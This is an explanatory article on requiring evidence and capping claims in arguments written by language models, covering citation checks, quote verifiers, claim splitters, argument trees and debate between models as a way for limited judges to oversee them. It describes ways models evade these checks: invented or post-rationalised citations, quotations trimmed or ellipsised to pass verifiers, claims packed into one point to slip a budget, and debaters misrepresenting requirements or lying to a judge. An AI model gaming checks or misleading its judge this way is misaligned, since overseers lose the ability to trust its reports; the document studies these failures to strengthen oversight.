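# Requiring Evidence and Limiting Claims in Arguments Written by Language Models

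## What the two rules require and what they are meant to prevent

A large language model learns from a large body of text to produce text of its own. People ask these models to draft arguments, such as policy briefs, legal memos, and cases for or against a decision. The models write fluently at almost any length, but fluent writing isn't reliably true. Two kinds of rule are meant to keep their arguments checkable. *Grounding* requires the model to tie each claim to an identified piece of evidence. A *claim limit* caps how many claims an argument may make, either directly or through a cap on words. For both rules, a *claim* is one statement that somebody could check on its own and find true or false.

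Suppose a city councillor asks a model to argue for a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy hours. The model writes 3,000 words containing forty claims. Most are accurate, but the model made up eight, including a fall in bus journey times that it attributes to a transport study nobody carried out. Some of the accurate claims are irrelevant, such as that London began charging drivers in 2003, which is almost no help in deciding whether the councillor's own city should.

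Suppose a reader has half an hour before a meeting to check an answer that makes forty claims, eight of them invented. If each claim takes six minutes to check, she can check five. If she picks those five at random, there is about a 31% chance that she misses all eight inventions, and if she catches only one, the other seven remain. Grounding shortens each check because she no longer has to find the evidence herself, and a claim limit reduces the number of checks. If the relevant passage is printed beside each claim and takes a minute to read, she can check thirty claims in the half hour. If the answer is also limited to fifteen claims, she can check them all in fifteen minutes.

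Researchers call someone in her position the *judge*: the person, or sometimes another model, that reads an argument and decides what to believe.

### Four questions about a citation

Grounding sounds like a single requirement, but a citation can fail in four ways, and each is harder to detect than the one before.

Does the source exist? The councillor's transport study fails here. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe invented references as relatively easy to spot. They associate them especially with models that have no means of looking documents up, such as the early versions of ChatGPT. (RAG is short for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds documents and hands them to the model, which then writes its answer with them in view.)

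One question is whether the quoted text occurs in the source. Software can check this by comparing strings of characters, and a quotation matched word for word in this way is a *verified quote*. A paraphrase has no exact string to match, so checking it depends entirely on the next question.

A source *supports* a claim if, read in context, it gives good reason to accept that claim. A verified quote may not do this. The sentence "bus journeys fell by a fifth" might come from a paragraph about a forecast, or from a critic's summary of a view that he goes on to reject. The checker also has to work out what the claim is. Wallat and colleagues give the example of an answer about the world's biggest penguin in which a citation is attached to the single word "tallest". The checker must use the rest of the sentence to reconstruct the claim, that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world,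 before comparing it with the source. A supported claim can still be false, because a model can correctly represent a document that is itself wrong.

*Citation faithfulness* concerns whether the model used the source it cites. Wallat and colleagues illustrate it with a model that answers "Berlin" to a question about the capital of Germany. The model may have taken the answer from a retrieved document, or it may have learned the answer in training and then picked out a document that agreed, which makes the reference a *post-rationalised citation*. Readers can't tell which happened, because the printed answer is the same either way. In the paper's formal definition, a citation is faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Some systems cannot meet the causal condition because they write the answer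 first and search for sources afterwards.

American school debating has similar tests for whether evidence exists, is quoted accurately and supports the claim. Under the National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Event Rules Manual* (2022), an idea that a debater cannot attribute to an identifiable source counts as the student's opinion, not as evidence. Evidence is "non-existent" if the debater cannot produce the original or if the original does not contain the evidence cited. "Distortion" means adding or deleting words, such as "not", in a way that significantly changes the author's conclusion. A "straw argument" is a position that an author sets out in order to refute it, and a debater who presents it as the author's own view breaks the rules even if the quotation is accurate. A debater who distorts evidence or cites non-existent evidence normally loses the round and is disqualified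 from the rest of the tournament. A debater who uses an unacknowledged straw argument loses the round.

These evidence rules contain no counterpart to the question of use, and probably could not. *Learning Classic Debate* (Hering, 2000), a student guide to a Minnesota format, explains that a printed schedule tells each team which side to argue. Every debater therefore has a conclusion before looking for sources.

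Wallat and colleagues argue that it matters whether a model used the documents it cites, because a reader who sees a correct citation assumes that the answer came from the document. Readers rely heavily on that assumption in law and medicine, where the documents are complex and support is hard to assess. The opposing view is that a judge who has read the passage and found that it supports the claim has good reason to accept the claim, however the model arrived at it. This seems right for claims the judge checks, but it is weaker for claims she takes on trust. It is also weaker for the argument as a whole, since a model that looks only for documents that agree with its answer will pass over the ones that don't.

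It also matters which claims have citations. In another of the paper's examples, someone asks how long a character in the novel *The Choice* spent in a coma. The model's answer has five citations for the book's title and the fact that it is a novel, but none for "three months". A scorer who averages over the citations present would not detect this omission.

### Why cap the number of claims

Grounding makes a claim easier to look up, but refuting a bad claim can still take a lot of effort, which is the reason for limiting claims.

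The best-known description of the problem comes from public debates about evolution. Scott (1994), in *Debates and the Globetrotters*, coined the phrase "Gish gallop" after Duane Gish, the leading debater of the Institute for Creation Research. She meant debates in which a creationist may run on for 45 minutes or an hour, raising far more points than the opponent can answer. In one of her examples, the creationist needs only one sentence to say that Stephen Jay Gould, a famous evolutionary scientist, has said that the fossil record does not support gradual evolution. The opponent must then explain that Gould was talking about the rate of evolutionary change, not whether evolution occurred, and that a scientist's fame does not make him right.

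Gould is a real person, and by Scott's account he did make a statement of this sort, but it doesn't support the claim it is cited for. A Gish gallop can therefore consist entirely of cited claims, and the famous names make it seem more credible.

Answering only a few of the points does not solve the problem either. Scott describes a "Yeah, but" reaction in which listeners accept the replies on intermediate fossils and radiometric dating but go home wondering why nobody addressed polonium halos. The points can also be true. In remarks to the *Los Angeles Times* that NCSE, the science-education organisation she used to direct, republished in 2023, Scott defined the gallop as a flood of information, "accurate or not", that the opponent cannot refute in the time available. The councillor's true but useless facts about London fit that definition.

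Scott was campaigning for one side and wrote from experience, without measurements. She also blamed lost debates on other things, mainly that the organisers filled the hall with creationist supporters, some arriving by the busload from local churches. Limiting the number of claims would not prevent organisers from filling the hall this way.

The general form of the complaint is Brandolini's law, that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. The Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini posted it on Twitter in January 2013. Jeff Yates, a Radio-Canada journalist who covers disinformation, said he needed three days to check a COVID-19 video that a pineapple importer had made in 15 minutes, a ratio of about a hundred to one, counting eight-hour days. Climate Home News' *Climate scientists urged to fight back against 'bullshit'* quotes the environmental researcher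 Philip Williamson, who wrote that most researchers who have argued online with pseudoscientists will know the law from experience.

Effectiviology's newsletter piece *Brandolini's Law* treats the law as a general observation with exceptions, and prefers the looser version that bullshit *often* takes more energy to refute than to create. Wrong dates and references to nonexistent reports are exceptions, because they take seconds to correct. One way to think about grounding is that it makes more errors this easy to correct. Brandolini also had human speakers in mind. A model can produce forty claims in less time than a person needs to read them, so making claims now takes far less effort than he was describing. Software that checks claims may also reduce the effort of refuting them, though how much is an empirical question.

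### The forms a claim limit can take

The most direct way to limit claims is to set a maximum number, such as five. Applying the limit requires a way to split sentences into separate claims, because one sentence can contain several. For example, "The charge cut traffic, which had risen for a decade, and paid for 200 buses" contains three.

A word limit avoids this difficulty because words are easy to count. But it restrains claims only indirectly, since a model short of words can drop the explanations and keep the assertions. This raises the *claim density*, the number of fact-checkable claims in a message or conversation. Human debaters got around time limits in a similar way long before language models. Many American school debaters practise "spreading", a blend of "speed" and "reading". They talk as fast as they can so that the other team leaves some arguments unanswered and the judge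 marks it down. A time limit alone doesn't stop this. Classic Debate allows each team 20 minutes of speeches in total, yet Hering, who describes the format in his guide, still expects hundreds of arguments in a single debate. The format therefore has another rule, under which any team that speaks rapidly to gain an advantage automatically loses. It doesn't limit the number of main arguments, though most teams offer two to four. Defenders of spreading reply that speed lets debaters go deeper than they could at a pace meant for lay judges. They have a point, because a cap also shuts out some good arguments.

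In an exchange between two sides, the limit can instead be one argument per turn, with the model waiting for the opponent's answer before moving to the next. Scott's own remedy for the gallop was similar. She proposed covering a small number of topics one at a time, with ten minutes for the opening speaker, five for the reply and two for a follow-up. She also found radio easier than the debating platform, because she could interrupt and question a claim as soon as Gish made it. Some formats protect the right of reply by controlling when arguments may appear. Hering wants every main idea presented within the first four speeches, since a new one near the end leaves the opponent less time to refute it. The rules of the MSPDP, a debate programme for middle schools, likewise bar new arguments from the rebuttal speech.

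Lastly, the budget can depend on the task, allowing perhaps two claims for a simple factual question and fifteen for a policy brief. This form is the most sensible in theory but the hardest to specify, because somebody has to decide in advance how many claims a question needs. A budget that is too small reduces the argument's *coverage*, the share of the relevant points that it includes, while one that is too large doesn't limit anything.

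### The faults in view

The table sets the faults that the two rules target beside three that they do not.

| Fault | What it looks like | Rule aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The model cites a study that nobody wrote | Grounding |
| Misquotation | The quoted words differ from those in the source | Grounding |
| Unsupported assertion | A claim has no source, or has one that does not bear it out | Grounding |
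| Overload | The argument makes more claims than the judge can check | Claim limit |
| Padding | True claims take up space without bearing on the question | Claim limit |
| One-sided selection | Every source is sound, and all of them favour one answer | Neither |
| Bad inference | The claims are true and the conclusion does not follow | Neither |
| Omission | A consideration that would change the decision never appears | Neither |

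A claim limit may even make omission worse, because a model allowed only five claims must leave something out, and a model arguing for one side has a reason to leave out whatever hurts its case.

Several kinds of evidence can help show whether the rules prevent even the faults they target. Theory, mostly mathematical models of an arguer facing a judge with little time, can show whether checkable or limited arguments would favour the truth under certain assumptions. Experiments with judges mostly use questions with known answers, so the experimenter can count how often judges are right with and without a rule. Experiments with ordinary readers measure what people come to believe or trust, often on contested matters with no answer key, and a more persuaded reader is not necessarily better informed. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method, allow many models to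 be compared on coverage and *precision*, the share of their claims that are correct, though a score is only as good as the method for splitting and checking the claims. Audits check how many of the citations that working systems produce exist, quote accurately and support what they should. They measure how often citations fail, but not how many readers the failures misled.

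## How the rules are enforced

The simplest way to enforce grounding is to tell a model to cite its sources and trust that it does. A stricter way is to build a *pipeline*, a fixed series of steps in which software or a second model checks each claim before a reader sees it. A full pipeline retrieves sources, selects passages, writes an answer, splits it into claims and checks each one. If a claim fails, the pipeline revises it, deletes it or declines to answer.

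### From search to answer

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built an early system that covers most of these steps. They trained GopherCite, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, to answer questions and back each answer with a quotation. The system sends the user's question to Google Search unchanged and takes the top results, whatever sites they come from. It then gives the model one document at a time and shortens any that are too long to fit, which can remove text that qualifies the passage that remains.

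The model writes into a template with three slots: a claim, the title of a document, and a quotation from that document. Language models write from left to right, so the claim comes before its quotation. Menick and colleagues express this as

P(answer, evidence | question, *c*) = P(answer | question, *c*) × P(evidence | answer, question, *c*)

where *c* stands for the retrieved documents. The evidence does not appear in the first factor on the right, so the model produces an answer first and then a quotation to go with it. The documents are in view from the start, and the answer may well come from them. But the paper makes no attempt to guarantee this, so GopherCite could still produce post-rationalised citations.

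To teach the format, the researchers had the original model write tens of thousands of candidate answers, and human contractors picked out about 5,000 good ones. After a short round of training on these, the model produced perfect quotations about 75% of the time. The researchers prevented the remaining errors with *constrained sampling*, which lets the model fill the quotation slot only with words that continue an exact passage from the document.

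Human raters then compared pairs of answers and marked whether each was plausible and whether its quotation supported it. A quotation counted as support only if it convinced the rater that the whole answer was true, without any extra information. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict the raters' preferences. For each question, the system drafts several answers and returns the one with the highest predicted score. It can also decline to answer if that score is too low. Declining fewer than a third of the questions raised the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported from 80% to 90% on factual questions, and from 67% to 80% on questions asking for an explanation.

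Other systems try to correct a failed claim. RARR, described in *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023), searches for evidence after a model has written its text, then edits the unsupported parts while keeping as much of the original as possible. An edited sentence is a new claim and needs its own check. *GRACE* (2026), a dataset of questions about Canadian law, avoids this problem by dropping every question with a citation that its software cannot find in the act.

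### Citing while writing or citing afterwards

GopherCite cites as it writes, while RARR finishes a draft and then looks for sources. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on four datasets, running nearly every method on the same small Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

Methods that add citations after writing the answer generally found more of the right sources than methods that cite while writing. On ALCE, a set of open-ended questions, the most elaborate method that cites afterwards included 75% of the citations in the answer key, against 37% for the most elaborate method that cites while writing. On FEVER, a set of factual claims, they included 74% and 27%, but citing while writing scored higher for correctness, 94% against 75%. On sentences from scientific papers, the two approaches were about equal. Human raters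 found every claim properly backed in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards, and in 69% of the answers with citations added during writing.

The FEVER result is hard to interpret. The paper defines correctness as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a score of 94% implies that the method found at least 89% of the right citations. Yet its coverage, which the paper defines in almost the same way, is only 27%. The methods also differ in more than timing, because the elaborate method for citing afterwards searches repeatedly and verifies the citations it attaches. Searching may explain much of its lead, since correctness on FEVER rose from 27% to 77% when Saxena and colleagues gave retrieved documents to the method that cites while writing.

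According to *C²-Cite* (2026), citing in a single pass is efficient but depends on the model following the required format, while a second pass adds computation. The paper also describes second passes that examine signals inside the model, such as attention patterns, to trace which source a sentence came from. These methods at least address whether the model used the source.

### Splitting an answer into claims

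A long answer must be split into separate claims before each claim can be checked. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a tool that does this in stages, using a language model at each one. It processes one sentence at a time, along with some of the surrounding text.

In the selection stage, the model drops sentences that contain nothing verifiable, such as pure opinion. If a sentence mixes fact and opinion, the model rewrites it to keep only the factual part. In the disambiguation stage, the model looks for sentences with more than one reading. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things, or that each did one. If the context doesn't settle the meaning, Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated"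 and extracts no claims from it. Between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences received this label, depending on the underlying model. In the decomposition stage, the model turns each remaining sentence into claims that can stand alone, with implied context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

The brackets matter because a claim can lose its meaning when a tool cuts it from its context. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, in which John Smith's support for government regulations clashed with the host's free-market views. The tool might extract "John Smith supports government regulations", which looks complete. A fact-checker could then find Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare and mark the claim false, although the original sentence was true. Missing context can also lead to a wrong confirmation.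 From a sentence calling Miller "the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies", the tool might extract "Miller has been described as an architect", which a search could confirm with a page about a John Miller who designs buildings.

To measure the problem, the researchers took claims extracted from 396 Microsoft Copilot answers and wrote a fuller version of each, with as much context as possible. They then searched for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts. For about 12% of Claimify's claims, the original and fuller versions got different verdicts. For another 7% to 8%, both versions passed, but the evidence for the original did not support the fuller one, as in the Miller case. The other splitters they tested did slightly worse.

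Missing dates are harder to detect. The sentence "The unemployment rate decreased in California" contains no ambiguous phrase, so Claimify may accept it, even though nobody can check it without knowing the period.

A pipeline also needs a policy for the sentences that a splitter sets aside. If the pipeline prints them unchecked, a model can avoid checks by writing vague sentences.

### Does the source exist?

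Software can check whether a cited work exists by looking it up in a database. The pipeline in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) first checks any DOI, a permanent identifier for publications, in the registry Crossref. It also searches for the title in Crossref and in Semantic Scholar, an index of academic papers. It scores each candidate on how well the title, authors, year and venue match, giving half credit for a year that is off by one. A score above 0.85 counts as a match. The pipeline labels doubtful cases "Unresolved", and these include real papers with incomplete records and invented ones that partly resemble real papers.

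This check is deterministic, meaning the same reference and the same database records always give the same result. However, someone chose the 0.85 threshold, and a different one would change the results for borderline cases.

Other systems ask a language model to compare the reference with the search results, which introduces judgement. In *CiteCheck* (2026), the model gives a score from 0 to 10, and a reference whose year is off by one or two gets a 6 or 7. Fixed thresholds then turn the score into a label, but the score itself can be wrong. *CiteAudit* (2026) leaves less to the model's judgement. It requires every word of the title to match, in order, but allows initials in place of authors' first names.

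### Does the quotation match?

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, built a quotation checker for debates between two models. The debaters argued for opposing answers to a question about a story that the judge could not read, and they marked their quotations with tags. The checker converts the quotation and the story to lower case, removes their punctuation, and searches the story for an exact match. It marks the quotation as verified if it finds one and as unverified if it doesn't. It does not check untagged quotations.

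Judges were told to trust only verified quotes, but the model judges sometimes believed unverified ones. The tool that verifies quotes makes no judgements of its own, so its errors come from its rules. For instance, stripping punctuation removes harmless differences between curly and straight quotation marks, but if it also deletes decimal points, "3.5 per cent" and "35 per cent" become the same string.

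Requiring an exact match also rejects some honest quotations. The model that wrote citations for *GRACE* often joined the opening words of a legal provision to the one subparagraph that applied, leaving out the text between. Lawyers quote this way, but an exact string search would have labelled these quotations fabricated. *GRACE* therefore sorts quotations into six tiers. It accepts those that match exactly, match apart from spacing and formatting, match apart from presentation such as section notes, or are assembled from fragments that all occur in the act. It does not accept partial or unsupported matches.

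*Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which examines medical answers, similarly accepts a quotation containing an ellipsis if the fragments occur in the source in the same order. It requires at least two fragments of ten or more characters and ignores shorter ones. "The charge did … reduce traffic" would therefore pass against a source that reads "The charge did not reduce traffic", which school debate rules call distortion. The support check that follows has to catch such cases.

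Formatting can make a correct quotation fail a word-for-word check. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) checked 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals and found 90.12% of them word for word in the source text. The true share was probably higher. For example, the database stored quotation marks with an extra backslash, so any quotation that contained a quotation mark failed.

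Software can also prevent misquotation while the model writes, as GopherCite's constrained sampling does. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) describes a program that tracks whether the model is writing a claim, a document's label or a quotation. Inside a quotation, the program allows only text that continues the source. Without this constraint, models often produced quotations that were a few words off, and the paper matched each one to the passage in the document that shared the most words with it.

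*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) found that competing debaters misrepresented the task's requirements to win over the judge. The paper's protocol includes exact matching of quotations, but it also asks debaters to look for weaknesses in their own claims, since a debater can quote a requirement exactly and still misinterpret it.

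### Does the source support the claim?

Comparing strings cannot show whether evidence supports a claim, so some systems use an *entailment model*, which is trained on pairs of texts to predict whether one must be true if the other is. Others give a general language model written instructions and use it as a grader.

Metropolitansky and Larson tried both the grader and the entailment model on 80 claims that they had labelled by hand. The grader disagreed with their labels on 5 claims, and the entailment model disagreed on 32 in one configuration and 12 in another. That favours the grader, but the task was easier than checking a citation. It only required judging whether an extracted claim followed from its source sentence and the nearby text, whereas a citation checker may have to read pages of a report. GPT-4o also both extracted the claims and graded them, so it may have repeated its own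 misreadings.

Enforcement depends heavily on the grader's instructions. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), on legal citations, includes a prompt that tells the grader to confirm that any quoted words appear on the cited page, then decide whether that page, rather than the case in general, supports the specific claim. The prompt also warns against accepting a page merely because it covers the same area of law. *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026) counts a citation as correct if the source states the claim or the reader can derive it from the source. It does not allow the grader to answer "unclear", which makes scoring simpler but forces a verdict on borderline cases.

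A grader may also give different verdicts on different runs. *Verifiable by Construction* uses three graders built on different models, all run at the provider's default temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Using several graders helps reveal disagreement, but different models can make the same mistake.

### Setting and counting the limits

Khan and colleagues strictly enforced a word limit on their debaters because model judges preferred longer arguments, even when these were worse. They asked for 100 words per argument and accepted 70 to 150. Asking was not enough, since one model sometimes overran by 70 words. Their software therefore requested three times as many drafts as it needed and discarded those outside the range. If too few were left, it cut overlong drafts short and marked the cut. The researchers also limited their critic, a model that suggests improvements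 to a draft, to 150 words and two bullet points. When it gave five points, debaters acted on all of them and ignored their own word limit.

The reply format can help enforce a limit of one attack and one defence per reply. The model fills in one field with an attack on a point its opponent has made and another with a defence of one of its own points, and software rejects any reply with extra fields. But the software cannot check whether the attack field contains more than one attack.

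A rule can require a minimum number of quotes, such as two verified quotes per argument. Software can count these exactly, but a model can meet the minimum with trivial quotes or by using the same one twice. Khan and colleagues told their debaters that repeating quotes brought no advantage, yet debaters arguing for the correct answer often lost because they repeated old quotes instead of presenting new evidence.

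Under a budget of *k* claims, either the model numbers its own claims or a separate splitter counts them. Having the model number them takes little compute but is easy to abuse. When an argument exceeds the budget, the system can send it back or ignore everything after the first *k* claims. Ignoring the excess encourages the model to put its best claims first. A later section compares models' scores under claim budgets and under the rule of one attack and one defence.

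The obvious way around a claim budget is to pack several claims into one sentence. Suppose the councillor's model may make three numbered points, and the first reads: "The popular 2019 charge, which cut bus delays and paid for 200 buses, has won over shopkeepers who first opposed it." This counts as one point but contains at least six claims, so three points like it would contain at least eighteen. The six are that the charge began in 2019, that it is popular, that it cut delays, that it paid for the buses, that shopkeepers opposed it, and that they later changed their minds.

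A splitter can show when a model has packed several claims into one, but the count depends on how finely it divides them. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example that California and New York banned plastic bags, which divides into one claim per state, and each of those could be divided further, down to "California exists". When they compared four splitters on the same Copilot answers, the totals ranged from 7,420 to 27,717 claims, partly because some splitters also extracted claims from sentences with nothing verifiable in them. A budget of five claims therefore means little unless the rule specifies the splitter. A word limit also restricts how much a model can pack in.

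### Argument trees

A tighter restriction applies to the shape of the argument. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024), a model writes one argument for a claim and one against it. It can then do the same for each of those arguments. The resulting tree has at most two levels below the claim and seven statements, including the claim itself. *ArgLLM-App* (2026), an interactive version of the system, stops generating at two levels to avoid overloading its users.

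The model gives each argument a *base score* between 0 and 1 for its strength when taken alone. A fixed rule called DF-QuAD then combines the scores from the bottom of the tree upwards. For an argument with base score *v*₀, it first works out the joint strength of the supporters:

*v*ₛ = 1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂)…

where *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on are the strengths of the individual supporters. It calculates the attackers' joint strength *v*ₐ in the same way, and a side with no arguments gets 0. The final strength is

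- *v*₀ if the two sides are equal
- *v*₀ − *v*₀(*v*ₐ − *v*ₛ) if the attackers are stronger
- *v*₀ + (1 − *v*₀)(*v*ₛ − *v*ₐ) if the supporters are stronger.

In the paper's example, the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain has a supporting argument scored 0.85 and an attacking argument scored 0.70. If the claim's strength starts at 0.5, it ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. The reported final strength is 0.75, which the rule gives if the claim starts at about 0.71. The system labels a claim true if its final strength is above 0.5, a threshold the researchers chose without tuning. Anyone who disputes a score can change it and see whether the verdict changes, which is the method's main attraction. But a model assigns the scores by judgement, so only the arithmetic is deterministic.

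Without a cap on the number of arguments, a Gish gallop (many weak arguments) could outweigh one strong argument under DF-QuAD's formula. Ten supporters with a strength of 0.2 each combine to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89, which outweighs a single attacker at 0.85. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) allows any number of arguments at each level, so its method could have the same weakness if it uses a similar rule.

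*Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2026) combines trees from several models and merges arguments that are similar enough. A merged argument gets the average or the highest of the original scores, so a point that three models make counts once, but ten different weak points would still add up. The paper also builds some trees from retrieved documents. In the original system, the model writes its arguments from memory, so the tree limits claims but doesn't ground them in sources.

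### One invented claim, check by check

Suppose a city called Marford considered a congestion charge and rejected it. Its final report contains the sentence "The congestion charge would have cut bus journey times by 20 per cent." Our councillor's model writes, "In Marford, the congestion charge cut bus journey times by 20 per cent." It cites the report with the quotation "The congestion charge cut bus journey times by 20 per cent". The quotation omits only the words "would have", but the claim is invented, because Marford never had a charge.

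| Check | How it works | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup in academic databases | Fixed rule | Probably "Unresolved", because a council report may not be listed |
| Comparison with web search results | A model's judgement under a strict rule | The source exists |
| Claim splitting | A model's judgement | One claim, ideally with "In Marford" kept |
| Quotation match, ignoring case and punctuation | Fixed rule | Unverified |
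| Word overlap with the source sentence | Fixed rule | 11 of 13 distinct words shared, or 0.85 |
| Support, with only the model's quotation in view | A model's judgement | Probably supported |
| Support, with the report's own passage in view | A model's judgement | Not supported, if the grader notices "would have" |
| Claim limit | A count that depends on the splitter | Within the limit |

If the splitter drops "In Marford", the support check could also wrongly pass the invented claim, because a search might find a different city where a charge did cut journey times by a fifth.

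The quotation match catches the error at first, but the model can pass on a second attempt without making the claim any truer. It could quote only "cut bus journey times by 20 per cent", which appears verbatim in the report. Or it could write "The congestion charge … cut bus journey times by 20 per cent", which passes a check that allows ellipses. Constrained sampling might not help, since it too may let a quotation begin mid-sentence. Catching the error then depends on a grader that reads the whole sentence in the report.

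An argument tree can't catch the invented Marford claim unless somebody checks the sources first. Suppose the tree is testing whether the councillor's city should introduce a charge, and the proposal starts at 0.5. The model gives the Marford claim, the supporting argument, a strength of 0.85. The attacking argument, that the charge would hurt low-paid drivers, gets 0.70. The proposal ends at 0.575 and passes. Without the Marford claim, it falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.15 and fails.

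A pipeline that revises claims would change this one to "A report estimated that a congestion charge would have cut bus journey times in Marford by 20 per cent". The new claim is true and has a verified quote, but it should get a much lower score because it is an estimate for a scheme that Marford rejected.

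## What theory predicts about checkable and limited argument

Even if every check in the pipeline worked perfectly, the judge would have time to check only a few claims and would have to take the rest on trust. Simple probability shows how much a claim limit would help her.

### Checking a few claims at random

Suppose an argument makes *n* claims, exactly one of which is false, and the judge checks *k* of them at random. She misses the false one with probability

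(*n* − *k*) / *n*

Suppose an argument contains one false claim and a reader checks three claims at random. She misses the false claim 90% of the time if the argument makes 30 claims and 70% of the time if it makes 10. If it makes only three, she always finds it.

The formula assumes that her checks are never wrong and that she has no idea where to look. A judge who knows the subject will start with the claims that look doubtful, and if the false claim is among them, she is more likely to find it than the formula predicts. But a fluent model's false claim may not look doubtful. The formula also assumes one false claim in an argument of any length, but longer arguments usually contain more.

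If each claim in an argument is true with probability 0.95, independently of the others, then all n claims are true with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.86 for 3 claims, 0.60 for 10 and 0.21 for 30. An argument with 14 or more claims is more likely than not to contain a false one.

At this error rate, three random checks turn up a false claim about 14% of the time, whatever the length of the argument. Limiting the number of claims therefore reduces the errors the judge misses, but doesn't help her catch more. If the three checks find no false claim, the chance that the argument still contains one is 75% with 30 claims, 30% with 10, and zero with 3.

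Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose the councillor's model takes its 30 claims from six reports, five from each, and misreading a report spoils all five. If it reads each report correctly 95% of the time, all 30 claims are true 74% of the time, compared with 21% if errors were independent. The conclusion may also not need every claim. If any 25 are enough, the model can misread one report, and the conclusion is supported about 97% of the time. The 0.95ⁿ result is a reason to distrust long chains of reasoning, in which one bad step ruins the conclusion, but a much weaker reason to distrust arguments that combine separate pieces of evidence.

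### Letting an opponent choose the check

A judge who checks claims at random spends most of her time on true ones. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed letting a rival model choose what she checks. Two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One wins exactly when the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

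In the paper's example, two debaters argue about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. All the relevant points and counterpoints form a huge tree, but the debate follows a single path through it, so the beaches and the weather never come up. If both debaters play well, the path they choose is evidence about the whole tree. This works only if exposing one flaw is enough to win, unlike in school debating, where judges penalise a team for leaving points unanswered.

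A debate can quickly narrow a large claim to one that a judge can check. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a million. She gives the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together imply the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

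Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge needs to read for problems like this. Alice writes down every step of a calculation, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks it against its two inputs. For a calculation of *s* steps, the judge reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million steps. A judge who instead checked one of the million steps at random would almost certainly miss a single error.

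The result assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and that each step of the argument can be checked mechanically against a table. Claims about congestion charges can't be checked this way. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on a broader assumption, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that whether this holds in any given setting is an empirical question. Their proposal also requires debaters of about equal ability, since a much stronger one could tell lies that the other cannot refute.

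### The pixel experiment

Irving and colleagues tested a toy version of debate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few of its non-blank pixels, chosen at random. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one non-blank pixel each, and could choose which pixels to show but couldn't lie about them. In effect, the game had both grounding and a claim limit.

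The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge during the search, so they played almost perfectly. In one version, both debaters committed to a digit at the start, and the judge picked the likelier of the two. In the other, the liar didn't have to commit and won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

| Pixels shown | Judge with random pixels | Debate, liar not committed | Debate, both committed |
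|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% correct | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% correct | 59.7% | 85.2% |

Comparing 59.4% with 88.9% is not quite fair, because choosing between two digits is easier for the judge than choosing among ten. However, the judge's accuracy also rose in the version without commitment, where it still had all ten digits to choose from. The researchers also set a strict test for the honest debater in the version with commitment, playing out all nine possible lies for each image and counting a loss if any succeeded.

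Committing to an answer in advance made a large difference because a liar who hasn't committed can change its answer to fit the pixels already shown. This suggests that a model writing under a claim limit should have to state its conclusion first.

In the remaining 11% of the six-pixel games, the liar won using only true evidence. In most of these games, the liar claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters could reveal only non-blank pixels. The rule kept an honest debater from disproving an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. Written arguments have a similar problem, since it is easier to quote what a report says than to show what it leaves out.

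### When nobody argues back

The councillor usually has one model and no opponent, so nobody tells her which claim to check. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, studied a very simple case of this problem. A speaker knows two facts that determine whether a request is justified, and the listener can check only one. The listener follows a rule that sets which fact to check and whether to agree for each thing the speaker might say. Glazer and Rubinstein look for the rule that most often leads to the right response. The speaker's message is useful even though the listener doesn't trust it, because it can help the listener choose which fact to check.

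Longer arguments are harder to verify. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a proof that no general method lets a judge with one untrusted arguer verify every kind of argument that relies on human judgements. Intuitively, if the conclusion depends on every judgement being right, the judge has to check them all.

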